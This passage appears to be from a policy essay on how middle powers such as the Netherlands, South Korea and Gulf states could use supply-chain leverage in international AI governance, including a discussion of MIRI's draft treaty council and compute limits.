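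Washington's changing policies have made this suspicion worse. ORF Middle East notes that India, the Gulf states and several countries in South-East Asia made their AI plans expecting the United States to keep advanced chips from China. When Washington allowed the H200 sales, these countries had reason to ask what their loyalty had gained them. A club that wants them to give up Chinese chips or refuse Chinese customers will have to offer something more reliable.

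Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone. Together, though, middle powers can keep some independence. Winter-Levy argues that control over a scarce part of the supply chain is valuable in almost every plausible future. The Dutch government can block exports of ASML's machines, for example, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory in AI chips. Countries that host data centres can decide whether to admit inspectors.

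This leverage is limited, because a Dutch ban on sales to the United States and China would hurt ASML, and both powers could retaliate. Middle powers are also more likely to use their position to demand access to frontier AI than to slow it down. Winter-Levy recommends that some of them demand access when the leaders are far ahead. If the leaders stop improving their systems, they can share the existing ones more safely, but they must still persuade their partners that they aren't keeping a better model secret.

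Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council could admit states with specific leverage over AI, possibly in exchange for their help with chip controls. Giving the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan a seat could make those controls stricter and easier for others to accept. But if every new member had a veto, each would make it harder to lower the limit on computation, which would need to fall by two-thirds a year if research continued at its present pace.
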